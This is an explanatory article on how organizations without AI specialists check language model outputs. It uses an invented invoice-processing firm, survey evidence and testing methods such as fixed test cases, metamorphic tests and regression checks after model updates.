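# How organizations without AI specialists check language model outputs in business workflows

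## What it means to check a language model's work

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text. Businesses and public bodies use language models to enter invoices, sort records, answer customers and draft reports. Many of them are non-specialist organizations, which means they have no staff whose job is to build or evaluate the models. They mostly buy the software ready-made. In *AI Adoption Research*, a 2025 survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 71% of British firms using language AI said they had bought it this way.

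Verification is any step that compares a model's output with something else, such as the original document, a bank statement, a clerk's entry or another model's answer, before or after somebody uses the output. Reading an output only to see whether it sounds right is not verification, and it is a poor test because language models can produce wrong answers that sound right.

### Why wrong answers read like right ones

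Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions, usually using people's ratings of its answers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why language models write smooth prose with unreliable details. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well, but birthdays follow no such pattern. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays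 wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training reduces such errors. But developers tend to choose between models by accuracy scores that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The 20% figure does not apply to invoices, where the amount is on the page and the model need not recall it, but a wrong amount still appears in the same tidy format as a right one.

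The wording of an answer seldom shows that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 142 factual questions, asking each once in full and once with the key reference missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". When the reference was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the answers they did give, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Across both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The questions came from general and specialist knowledge tests, so the error rates are no guide to office work, but the lack of hedging is a reason not to rely on tone to spot errors.

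Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced the internal components that produce a model's stated confidence and found that they respond to the answer the model has already selected, largely regardless of whether that answer is true.

### Drafting and volume work

How much damage a fluent error does depends on who reads the output before it is used. When workers use a model for drafting, they read the letter or summary it produces, then edit it or throw it away. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers in 21 small Kenyan and Nigerian firms in 2023. They found that getting a draft was rarely the hard part. The effort went into making it defensible enough to send to a client, which they call "release work". The person doing that work knows what the letter is for and will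 have to answer for it.

In volume work, the model handles items one after another, and its outputs go straight into a ledger, a database or a customer's inbox. No one has asked for a particular output or is waiting to read it, so a check happens only if the organization has built one into the process. Someone must have decided which items to check, what to check them against, and who pays for the checking.

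Usage figures give a rough sense of how the two settings differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its September 2025 *Economic Index* that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets a firm's own software call the model, followed automation patterns. The share in its chat app was about 50%. The 77% figure is out of date, because PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the programming interface's automation share fell sharply in Anthropic's later data. It attributed the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Automation is also a broader category than volume work, since it could include a single letter that a worker delegates entirely to the model.

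### An invented firm with 10,000 invoices

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and a language model reads each one and records it in the accounts. It misreads the amount on 100 of them (1%), sometimes because a digit is smudged and sometimes because it mistakes the subtotal for the total. It also gives the wrong tax code to every invoice from a foreign supplier, which affects another 50 (0.5%). The clerks it replaced made errors on 1% of invoices.

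The misread amounts are random errors, which fall on scattered items with no common cause. The wrong tax codes are a systematic error, which recurs on all or most items of some kind because those items share a cause. A likely cause here is that nobody put the firm's rule for foreign suppliers into the model's instructions, so the model applies whatever code is usual elsewhere.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on a definition given elsewhere in the source, as when a contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit, but withheld the definition. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 229 of 761 questions about made-up company vocabularies wrong. On 93 of those (41%), ten further attempts all produced the same wrong answer. Supplying the definition raised accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition the model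 wrote from general knowledge raised it only to 71%. In real contracts, supplying the source definition corrected only about half of the errors, so a firm that adds a missing definition still has to check whether it fixed the error.

Other errors change from one attempt to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, all wrong. An error is systematic if it repeats across items, not just across attempts at the same item. A model may read a smudged 7 as a 1 every time it processes an invoice, but the error is still random because nothing connects it with the next invoice. The tax code error is systematic because all 50 foreign invoices share it, and next month's 50 will too unless somebody changes the instructions.

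A silent error triggers no alarm, complaint or mismatch when it happens. If the model records $1,900 as $1,600 and the firm pays $1,600, the supplier will probably write in. But a wrong tax code doesn't change the supplier's payment, so the supplier is unlikely to complain. Automatic arithmetic checks may not catch it. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a test that the net amount, the tax and any rounding add up to the gross amount, but an invoice with correct figures and the wrong tax code passes it.

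### What an accuracy of 98.5% hides

The model gets 150 invoices wrong in a month, an accuracy of 98.5%. (This assumes that no invoice has both faults; on average, half an invoice a month would.) The clerks' accuracy was 99%. A manager who compares the two sees a loss of half a percentage point and may well accept it in exchange for the hours saved. The comparison looks different when the same month's invoices are split by type of supplier.

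| Supplier | Invoices | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 9,950 | 100 | 99.0% |
| Foreign | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 98.5% |

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so a group that makes up 0.5% of the invoices can lower the total by at most half a point, however badly the model handles it. Another model with 150 random errors and no tax-code fault would also score 98.5%, but on average fewer than one of its errors a month would fall on a foreign invoice. The firm would need to treat the two models differently. One corrected instruction might remove all 50 tax-code errors, and anyone who found and understood one of them could list the other 49, but finding one misread amount doesn't help the firm locate the other 99.

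Accuracy on real documents is similarly uneven. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scored several systems on paper bank checks, field by field, using a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missed values. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.97 on the amount and 0.77 on the date. Its average over four fields, about 0.90, does not show which field is least reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, did worst on dates, at 0.47, because it returned far too many of the date-like strings on the page, with 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones.

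Researchers call the remedy disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a separate score for each group of items. It requires more checking, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a fixed budget has to be divided among many groups. Someone also has to think of the right groups. The firm would produce the table above only if someone there suspected that results might differ for foreign invoices.

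An accuracy figure can also mislead if the reader mistakes its unit. The extraction tool in *Invoice Information Extraction* got 94% of fields right, not 94% of invoices. If each invoice had ten fields and errors were independent, only 0.94 to the tenth power, or 54%, of invoices would be entirely correct. A buyer needs to know what each figure counts before comparing a vendor's 94% with the invented firm's 98.5%.

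### Reference answers and catch rates

Scoring a model's output requires a reference answer, which is the answer the scorer treats as correct, whatever its source. Anyone who can read an invoice can supply the reference answer for its amount, but the tax code requires someone who knows the tax rule. If that person makes the same mistake as the model in applying the rule to foreign invoices, the model's tax codes for those invoices will score 100% even though they are wrong.

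Careful researchers can also make mistakes when checking a model's work. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two team members scored the models' answers and agreed closely with each other. A later audit found that many replies that only asked for the missing information had been marked incorrect, against the team's own rules. In the batch that both members scored, they had made the same mistake on all 19 such replies. The audit changed 247 labels. Wu and Xiao, who had a model draft their answer keys, had two other models check 20 keys from each set against the source. Both supported 18 of the 20 keys for the made-up vocabularies but only 13 of the 20 for real contracts.

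The catch rate of a check is the share of existing errors that it finds. Suppose a reviewer at the invented firm notices 80 of the 100 misread amounts and none of the 50 wrong codes. The overall catch rate is 80 out of 150, or 53%, but the rate is 80% for amounts and zero for codes, so a single catch rate can mislead in the same way as a single accuracy figure. It is also harder to obtain, because the firm can count the errors the reviewer found but does not know the total until someone has compared every invoice, or a well-chosen sample, with reference answers.

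### Six kinds of check

Organizations without specialists have six kinds of check within reach.

- Fixed test cases are a stored set of inputs with reference answers, which the firm runs through the model before launch and again after changes.
- In a dual run, the old process and the model both do the same work for a period, and the firm compares their results.
- Full review means that a person looks at every output before anyone uses it.
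- In a spot check, a person looks at a sample of outputs and draws a conclusion about the rest.
- Reconciliation compares outputs, or their totals, with a record that somebody produced independently, such as a supplier's statement.
- In a second-model check, one language model judges or repeats the work of another.

Fixed test cases and dual runs can also serve as an acceptance test, in which the firm sets a pass mark in advance and may use the system only if it passes.

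### What a firm without specialists lacks

A specialist team would start with labelled data, which are past inputs paired with verified answers. The invoice firm's old ledger is close to this. But the clerks got 1% of its entries wrong, so a perfect model would score 99% against it, and the firm would have to check each disagreement to find out whether the model or the ledger was wrong.

The organization also needs a copy of the workflow for testing, where a wrong entry can't trigger a payment or reach a tax return. Ready-made products do not always include one, and model vendors can discontinue their testing tools. According to its retirement schedule, OpenAI plans to shut down its Evals dashboard, a service for testing model outputs, on November 30, 2026. It refers customers to Promptfoo, a tool made for software developers.

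Access to the model's internals is even rarer. Some services return the probability that the model assigned to each word, which engineers can use to detect changes in the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the working model connections on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, supply these probabilities. For the tax-code fault, more technical signals might not have helped much. Wu and Xiao tested whether disagreement among ten answers, or low stated confidence, identified the errors on familiar words that a source had redefined, and found that both did about as well as chance.

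The firm also has little control over when the model changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a vendor's update can alter an application's behavior without notice and that the damage may go undetected until users complain. It recommends pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model by name. Some model names move from one version to another. OpenAI moved "chat-latest" to a newer model on October 7, 2026, and it advises businesses to use other names for production work. But pinned versions expire. OpenAI will stop accepting requests for GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, and it tells customers to run representative requests through the old and new models before they switch.

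Models also sometimes change under names that are supposed to refer to a fixed version. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model connections at ten providers for more than four months and tracked the word probabilities returned. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public and none on OpenAI's 19 connections. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer. The method can detect a change but not whether it made the answers better or worse. A firm that buys a finished invoice product is even further removed from the model, because the product's maker chooses the model and receives the vendor's retirement notice.

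## How much checking firms and workers report

In a telephone survey for the UK government, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking. In an international survey, 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. These figures can both be right, because the British firms described their oversight in general, while the international figure includes everyone who has ever skipped an evaluation. Neither figure measures the share of outputs that somebody checks, which a firm would need to know to estimate how many errors get through.

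### What British firms told the government

The 84% comes from DSIT's survey. Between February 12 and May 2, 2025, interviewers telephoned private businesses with at least five employees, asked for the person responsible for technology, and completed 3,500 interviews. They asked the 700 firms that were using AI the question about human oversight.

| Human input or checking | Share of AI-using firms |
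|---|---|
| Significant | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies | 1% |
| Don't know | 3% |

The 84% is the sum of the top two rows. The answer options contain no numbers, so a manager whose staff verify every figure and a manager whose staff skim most drafts could both choose "significant". The options also combine input with checking. A firm whose employees write careful instructions and reword the results could truthfully report significant input even if nobody compares the text with a source. (The exact question is unclear, because DSIT's report prints the wording of a different one under these results.)

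The answers also depend on what firms use AI for. Among firms that used it or planned to, 77% named content creation as a purpose and 47% named automation, so many of the answers probably describe drafting, where somebody reads the output anyway. The hypothetical invoice firm could report significant checking because its staff read every letter the model drafts, even if nobody looks at any of the 10,000 invoices.

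Among AI-using firms, 87% of those with five to nine employees and 87% of those with 250 or more reported at least some checking, compared with 77% of those with 50 to 249. DSIT doesn't explain the difference. It may be that in the smallest firms the person who answered the phone survey also uses the tool and reads its output, while the largest firms have formal rules, and some firms in between have neither.

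DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews, some with firms that did not use AI. Most firms said somebody always reviewed the outputs, usually the employee who had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. At one very small firm, whoever generated a blog post had to know the subject well enough to proofread it. A manager who reports "significant" checking may therefore be describing what colleagues are supposed to do, with no record of whether they do it.

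Some firms did no checking. They tended to use AI rarely or to have started recently, and often saw no need to check ChatGPT's output. A small construction company that used Copilot and ChatGPT about once a month did not monitor either tool. But one large firm, in the agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy group, used ChatGPT mainly for time-saving tasks and said there was "no oversight required". A very small retailer, by contrast, said that AI "gets it wrong quite a lot of times", which led to problems with refunds and false information.

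Only 9% of the 38,983 businesses that interviewers called completed the survey. DSIT weighted the answers so that the sample matched British business by size and sector. But firms willing to spend 20 minutes on a government survey may also be more careful with AI, and the weighting would not correct for that.

### What workers admit

The University of Melbourne, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed some 48,000 people in 47 countries and published the results in 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work due to AI. The 66% is a share of employees who use AI at work, not of all employees, according to two of the researchers, Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

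The 66% figure doesn't show how much AI output goes unchecked, because a single lapse is enough to put a worker in that group. Suppose every worker uses one AI output each working day, or 220 a year, and skips the evaluation at random on one output in 200. The chance that a worker evaluates all 220 is 0.995²²⁰, or 33%. About 67% of workers would then skip at least one evaluation within a year, even though workers evaluated 99.5% of all outputs. The figure would also be about 66% if two-thirds of workers never evaluated anything and the rest always did, but then workers would evaluate only about a third of outputs.

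The 56% figure for mistakes has a different weakness, because it leaves out mistakes that workers don't know about. A clerk who passes on the model's wrong tax code for a foreign supplier, and never hears about it, would truthfully answer that AI had caused no mistakes.

Survey answers also suggest that skipped evaluations didn't cause all the mistakes that workers reported. In KPMG's (2025) separate results for Australia, 57% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes due to AI. Since the second share is slightly larger, some of the people who made mistakes must have said that they had never skipped an evaluation.

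### What businesses reported in 2026

The design software company Figma commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey more than 1,000 Australian working professionals and 200 senior decision-makers at organizations that have 20 or more employees and actively use generative AI. In November 2026, Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reported that 27% of the professionals and 28% of the decision-makers said their organization shares AI-generated work with customers and internal stakeholders without checking it first. Even if YouGov chose the 200 decision-makers at random, the 28% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

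About nine in ten people in each group agreed that human judgment is the essential foundation of customer trust, so some of them must be at organizations that send out unchecked work. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since 59% of the decision-makers called fixing AI output one of the most time-consuming parts of their job.

Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in four world regions, 847 of them top executives. Its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26% of the executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached outsiders or board members, and that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review.

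The 84% measures confidence, not how much checking firms do. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, which dates the survey to May 2026, describes the question as covering AI outputs that appear in annual reports without human review. An executive can feel confident about unreviewed output and still have people review the annual report. Among the practitioners in the sample, 76% were at least somewhat confident.

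The 26% may understate how many firms let an error out, because it counts a firm only if an internal audit looked at its AI use and found the error. The figure also doesn't show how often errors get out, since a firm with one wrong number in a thousand pages counts the same as a firm with errors in every report.

An IBM-commissioned survey produced a much higher number, but it covered all AI-related incidents, including data leaks and security breaches as well as wrong answers. It therefore can't serve as an estimate of output errors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that four in five executives said such an incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those, 40% said their organization had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response. Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives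 between September 14 and 24, 2026, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Between May 4 and June 8, 2026, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). McKinsey asked whether their organizations had determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop, for example to validate their accuracy. Those McKinsey calls "high performers" were more likely than others to say yes. These are respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organization's operating profit to AI and also describe its value as significant.

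That result does not show that validation rules raise profits. High performers also invest more in AI and redesign more of their workflows, and they may also be better run, any of which could explain their results. The survey included only 92 high performers, so a percentage near 50 for that group has a margin of error of about ten points. The result also doesn't show whether anyone follows the rules about when a person must validate an output. The survey separately asked which AI risks organizations were working to reduce, and inaccuracy was one of the options. High performers were working on more risks overall, but the differences that Tinkoff and colleagues highlight concern security weaknesses and unauthorized actions by AI systems.

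In July 2024, McKinsey asked people at organizations using generative AI how much of the AI's output employees reviewed before use. In the results, published in March 2025, about 27% said that employees reviewed all of it, and a similar share said that they reviewed 20% or less. These are respondents' estimates and are now more than two years old, but they suggest that practice varied widely between organizations.

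### Why the figures seem to conflict

| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Technology leads at 700 British firms using AI | How much human input or checking the firm applies | 84% at least some |
| Melbourne Business School | Employees who use AI at work, 47 countries | Whether they have used output without evaluating it | 66% yes |
| KPMG | Employees in Australia | Whether they have relied on output without evaluating its accuracy | 57% yes |
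| Dynamic Business | Professionals and decision-makers in Australia | Whether their organization shares AI work unchecked | 27% and 28% yes |
| Workiva | 847 executives, four world regions | Whether audits found AI errors that reached boards or outsiders | 26% yes |

In the two Australian results, twice as many people admitted relying on output they had not evaluated as said that their organization shares unchecked work. Part of this gap comes from the different questions. A worker might use an unevaluated summary only to prepare for a meeting, or a colleague might check a draft before it reaches a customer. The samples and dates also differ, so the wording does not explain the whole gap.

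In the Figma survey, professionals and decision-makers gave almost the same answer about their organization, which is some evidence that the conflict isn't due to managers not knowing what their staff do. Seniority seems to matter more for opinions about how well things are going. In the same survey, 94% of leaders said their teams now get from concept to finished product faster, compared with 80% of professionals. Executives in Workiva's survey were also more confident than practitioners. McKinsey's sample leans heavily toward senior people, and 72% of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs were senior managers or above.

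Managers don't know about all the AI use in their firms, because some workers hide it. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they had avoided revealing when they used AI for work and had presented AI-generated content as their own. In a survey of Australian workers reported by SMBtech, a trade news site, 45% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they can't, and 34% had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing it. DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot measure such use, because its interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology. Nobody has shown that hidden use gets less checking than approved use, but a worker who hides it can hardly ask a colleague to check the output for AI errors. If hidden use does get less checking, the 84% is too high for AI use in those firms as a whole.

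Most of the companies that paid for these surveys sell products or services that a worried reader might buy. Workiva's announcement quotes its chief financial officer saying that finance chiefs need platforms that connect AI to auditable data, which is how Workiva describes its product. IBM, KPMG and McKinsey sell AI services or advice. The British government has an interest too, since it commissioned its survey to support a plan for wider AI adoption. These interests don't make the numbers false, but sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers go in the headline. For example, a company that sells audit software has more reason to ask whether any error got out than how rare such errors are.

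The British survey is probably the most relevant to organizations without AI specialists, despite its vague answer options. Firms with fewer than 50 employees made up 91% of its weighted sample, and 54% of those using AI said limited AI skills were holding back wider use. By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and IBM surveyed only organizations with at least 1,000 employees.

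### What checking consists of in 21 small businesses

A survey answer such as "some checking" leaves out what the person actually does. Abdulhamid and colleagues at Microsoft Research Africa asked about this in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, held between July and October 2023, with 18 people working in Kenya and nine in Nigeria. Seven of the 27 belonged to the same law firm, and all had used a generative AI tool for work at least three times a week over the previous six months. The group is too small and too carefully selected to show how common any practice is, and the evidence is mostly what people said they did. But most participants dealt with clients directly, so they could explain what had to happen before an AI-assisted document left the business.

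The law firm had the most organized arrangement. One of its partners would not rely on ChatGPT for legal research because its information was dated and its maker had not promised to keep it current with legislation. Staff could start from an answer but then had to consult the statutes and government reports. A librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed a law. This check is a form of reconciliation that does not depend on the person who wrote the draft.

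Other businesses had simpler checks that a document had to pass before anyone outside saw it. The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company said that someone had to fact-check drafts and that staff could not copy AI output straight into their work. A financial consultant cross-checked every response before using it. When a check is one person's habit, as the consultant's was, nobody else will notice if that person stops.

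Workers often checked a claim because they expected to have to defend it. A sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed correct, they still had to research references that would support it in front of others. The links the tool supplied kept leading to pages that did not exist, and the lead concluded that the answer was right but its source was "nonexistent". Tracing a source takes more work than checking an invoice amount because the worker first has to find a document that could confirm or refute the claim.

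This part of the study is dated. One participant was using a version of ChatGPT whose information ended around September 2021. Many current tools search the web before they answer, so dead links may well be less common now. But a working link shows only that a page exists, and someone still has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

Some participants compared tools. The financial consultant gave three tools the same prompt, and a trainer in the power industry kept what several answers had in common and used their own judgment for the rest. Comparing answers did not always show which one was right. When a legal professional challenged an answer, the tool gave a different one, and the lawyer had to decide which to believe.

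Participants also kept certain tasks away from AI. The head of research at a printing and design company would accept an analysis from a model but would "never allow it to make financial decisions". One participant took statistics only from Google and industry websites, and the head of a creative writing business would not ask ChatGPT a factual question such as who the president of Ghana is. Banning AI from a task leaves no output to check, but it also gives up any time the model would have saved, and it works only if people can tell in advance which tasks to ban.

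Apart from the bans, these practices deal with one document at a time, so they are hard to apply to high-volume work such as posting 10,000 invoices a month.

The interviews also show that workers often check outputs against their own knowledge. Participants knew the local market, so they noticed when outputs relied on Western or American assumptions, and they substituted local sources or rewrote the text. One partner in a contracting business, however, had used AI to help write a joint proposal in a field where the partner had no deep experience, and believed that the result went well beyond what many experienced people had contributed. Abdulhamid and colleagues point out that interviews alone cannot establish whether the proposal was good or only well phrased. The power industry trainer advised people to use AI only within their own expertise, because outside it "you cannot review it, you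 cannot check". A reviewer who does not know the local rule will approve the same wrong assumption every time it appears, and can still accurately report in a survey that a person checks every output.

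## Fixed test cases before launch and after changes

Someone who knows the relevant rules, such as the tax rule for foreign suppliers, writes down the correct answers to a fixed set of test cases once. The firm can then compare any model's outputs with those answers, before launch as an acceptance test and again after every change. This method is good at finding systematic errors if the test cases include the kind of item those errors affect.

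### Building the test from past invoices

Test cases drawn at random from past work can easily miss a rare kind of item. Foreign suppliers send 0.5% of the invented firm's invoices, so a random draw of 200 invoices would contain one foreign invoice on average, with a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none.

The firm should therefore begin by listing the kinds of invoice it receives. The clerks who used to enter them are the best people to ask, because they remember which ones caused trouble. The firm then picks cases of every kind, however rare, and gives each kind its own pass mark. The list might look like this:

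| Kind of invoice | Cases | Must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, clean copy | 40 | 39 |
| Domestic, poor scan | 40 | 37 |
| Foreign supplier | 20 | 20 |
| Credit note | 20 | 20 |
| More than one tax rate | 20 | 19 |

The pass mark for each type of test case depends on what an error would cost. A credit note reduces what the firm owes, so the firm will overpay if the model enters one as a bill. Poor scans are hard for clerks too, and the firm may accept a few failures on them if people check those entries later.

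Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend the same arrangement to software teams in *Test Before You Deploy*. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, format its data correctly every time and commit no security violations. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition and that nobody has worked out how to set them properly. A firm should at least set its thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model scored.

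Every case needs reference answers, and *Invoice Information Extraction* recommends a separate one for each field, such as the supplier, the date and the total. Copying them from the ledger would also copy the clerks' mistakes. It is safer for two people to work through the invoices separately and then resolve their differences, and at least one of them must know the tax rules. At five minutes per invoice per person, 140 cases would take about 23 hours of work in total. If the two can't agree on an answer, the rule is probably unclear, and the firm needs to clarify it before adding it to the model's instructions.

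A spreadsheet can compare amounts and codes with the reference answers automatically. Letters and replies to customers are harder to check because a model seldom words a reply the same way twice. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) raises this difficulty in testing generative AI applications. The reference answer for a letter or reply can be a short list of facts. If a customer asks to return something after 40 days and the limit is 30, the reply must state the limit and not promise a refund. Somebody usually has to read the replies to check this, so the firm can test fewer cases.

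Staff may also reword the model's instructions until all 140 invoices pass, in which case the score will overstate how well the model handles other invoices. They can guard against this with little effort by setting aside a few cases of each kind until they finish rewording.

Even a well-built test set can't measure rare random errors well. If the model misreads 1% of amounts, 80 ordinary domestic invoices will contain fewer than one misread on average, so the test can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. A large random sample of live work is better for measuring such rates. The test set would catch the tax-code fault, because all 20 foreign cases would fail.

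### Running each case several times

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on 25 programming prompts, entered by hand into the web versions of seven Claude models. They ran each prompt three to five times, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that also measured this variation while comparing OpenAI models from March and June 2023. When they asked the same version again, its answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one measurement and 7.0% in another.

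Many models used to have a setting called temperature, which customers could lower to make the answers less random. GPT-5 doesn't offer it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says it was removed from the October 21, 2026 version of the company's programming interface. Even the lowest setting never guaranteed identical answers. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) cites research that traced most of the remaining variation to how many requests the vendor's server processes together, which customers can't control.

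A steady total can hide this variation. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. About 96% of its output was valid each time, but the number of valid cases changed from run to run for 10 of the requirements.

Suppose the model misreads a particular smudged invoice on one attempt in five. A single run will miss the problem 80% of the time. If the firm runs the case five times and passes it only when all five answers are right, the chance of missing the problem falls to 0.8⁵, or 33%. Five runs of 140 cases produce 700 outputs, which is manageable if a spreadsheet compares them. Repetition doesn't help detect the tax-code fault, because the model gets those invoices wrong every time.

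The firm should keep every output, along with the date, the exact name of the model and the wording of the instructions. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a failure is new.

### Testing when nobody has the right answer

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer in advance, or finding it would take too much effort. Software testers call this the oracle problem, after their term for whatever determines whether an output is correct. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* why ready-made language models have made the problem worse. A team that trained its own model had to collect examples with known answers first and could keep some for testing, but a firm that buys a model can start using it without collecting any.

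A metamorphic test can reveal some errors even when the tester doesn't know the correct output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, reordering the lines of an invoice should not change its total. If the model records a total of $800 for the original and $650 for the reordered version, at least one of them must be wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word in a review with a synonym, which should not change whether a model labels the review as positive or negative.

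One such rule applies to many inputs, which *LLMORPH* (2026) describes as a key advantage of the method. The firm could reorder the lines of 1,000 past invoices and check all the totals without writing any reference answers.

But reordering the lines of a foreign invoice and checking that the tax code stays the same won't catch a model that consistently assigns the wrong code. A better test for this fault would change the supplier's address from domestic to foreign and check that the tax code changes too. That would catch a model that gives foreign invoices the domestic code, but not one that switches to a different wrong code. Catching both errors requires a reference answer from somebody who knows the tax rule.

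Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 apparent failures, of which only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the method's limits when applied to language, where a small change of wording can alter the meaning. Rules about invoice totals are stricter, so they should produce fewer false alarms.

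### Rerunning the cases after a change

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check that what worked before still works. Suppose the invoice firm finds the tax-code fault and adds a rule about foreign suppliers to the model's instructions. It should rerun all 140 cases, including the domestic ones, because the new rule may lead the model to apply the foreign code to a domestic supplier with a foreign bank account. The firm should also add a case for every error that gets through in live work, so that it notices if a later change brings the error back.

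A change can introduce new errors even when the overall score improves. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five OpenAI models label online comments and discussions as toxic or not, using four versions of the instructions. They treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations they tested. In 88% of the combinations where it rose, at least one answer that had been right became wrong.

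The new errors were also unevenly spread. In one of the two data sets, discussions from the software site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the items but 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each kind of item separately and failing an update only when the score for a kind drops by more than a set amount. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6% with the simplest instructions but raised it by 5.1% with instructions that included two examples, so a firm may have to rewrite its instructions when the model changes.

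Those models are no longer in use, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found the same pattern in small models whose weights are public. In the five main pairs of old and new versions, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 121 and 296, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those. In another test, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Current commercial models are much stronger, so these rates don't carry over to them. Sheng and Lu also looked for measurements that would predict which answers an update would break, but none worked for every task and every update. Most also required access to a model's internals.

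Comparing two versions doesn't always require reference answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often the old and new versions choose a different outcome for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a person. The invoice firm could compare fields in a similar way. If it ran last month's 10,000 invoices through both versions and the fields differed on 80, someone could inspect those 80. Some would differ by chance, and others might be improvements. The comparison would miss any fault both versions share. For example, if neither has the rule for foreign suppliers, the tax codes may match and still be wrong.

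### What can change without the firm's doing

Vendors retire models on their own schedule. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model began to fail on November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but on October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before switching.

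These retirements also affect people who don't write code. Make, a tool for building automated workflows without programming, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. A stopped workflow is easy to notice. The greater danger is that someone will switch to a new model without testing it, in a hurry to resume processing invoices. A firm that already has test cases can check the replacement the same day.

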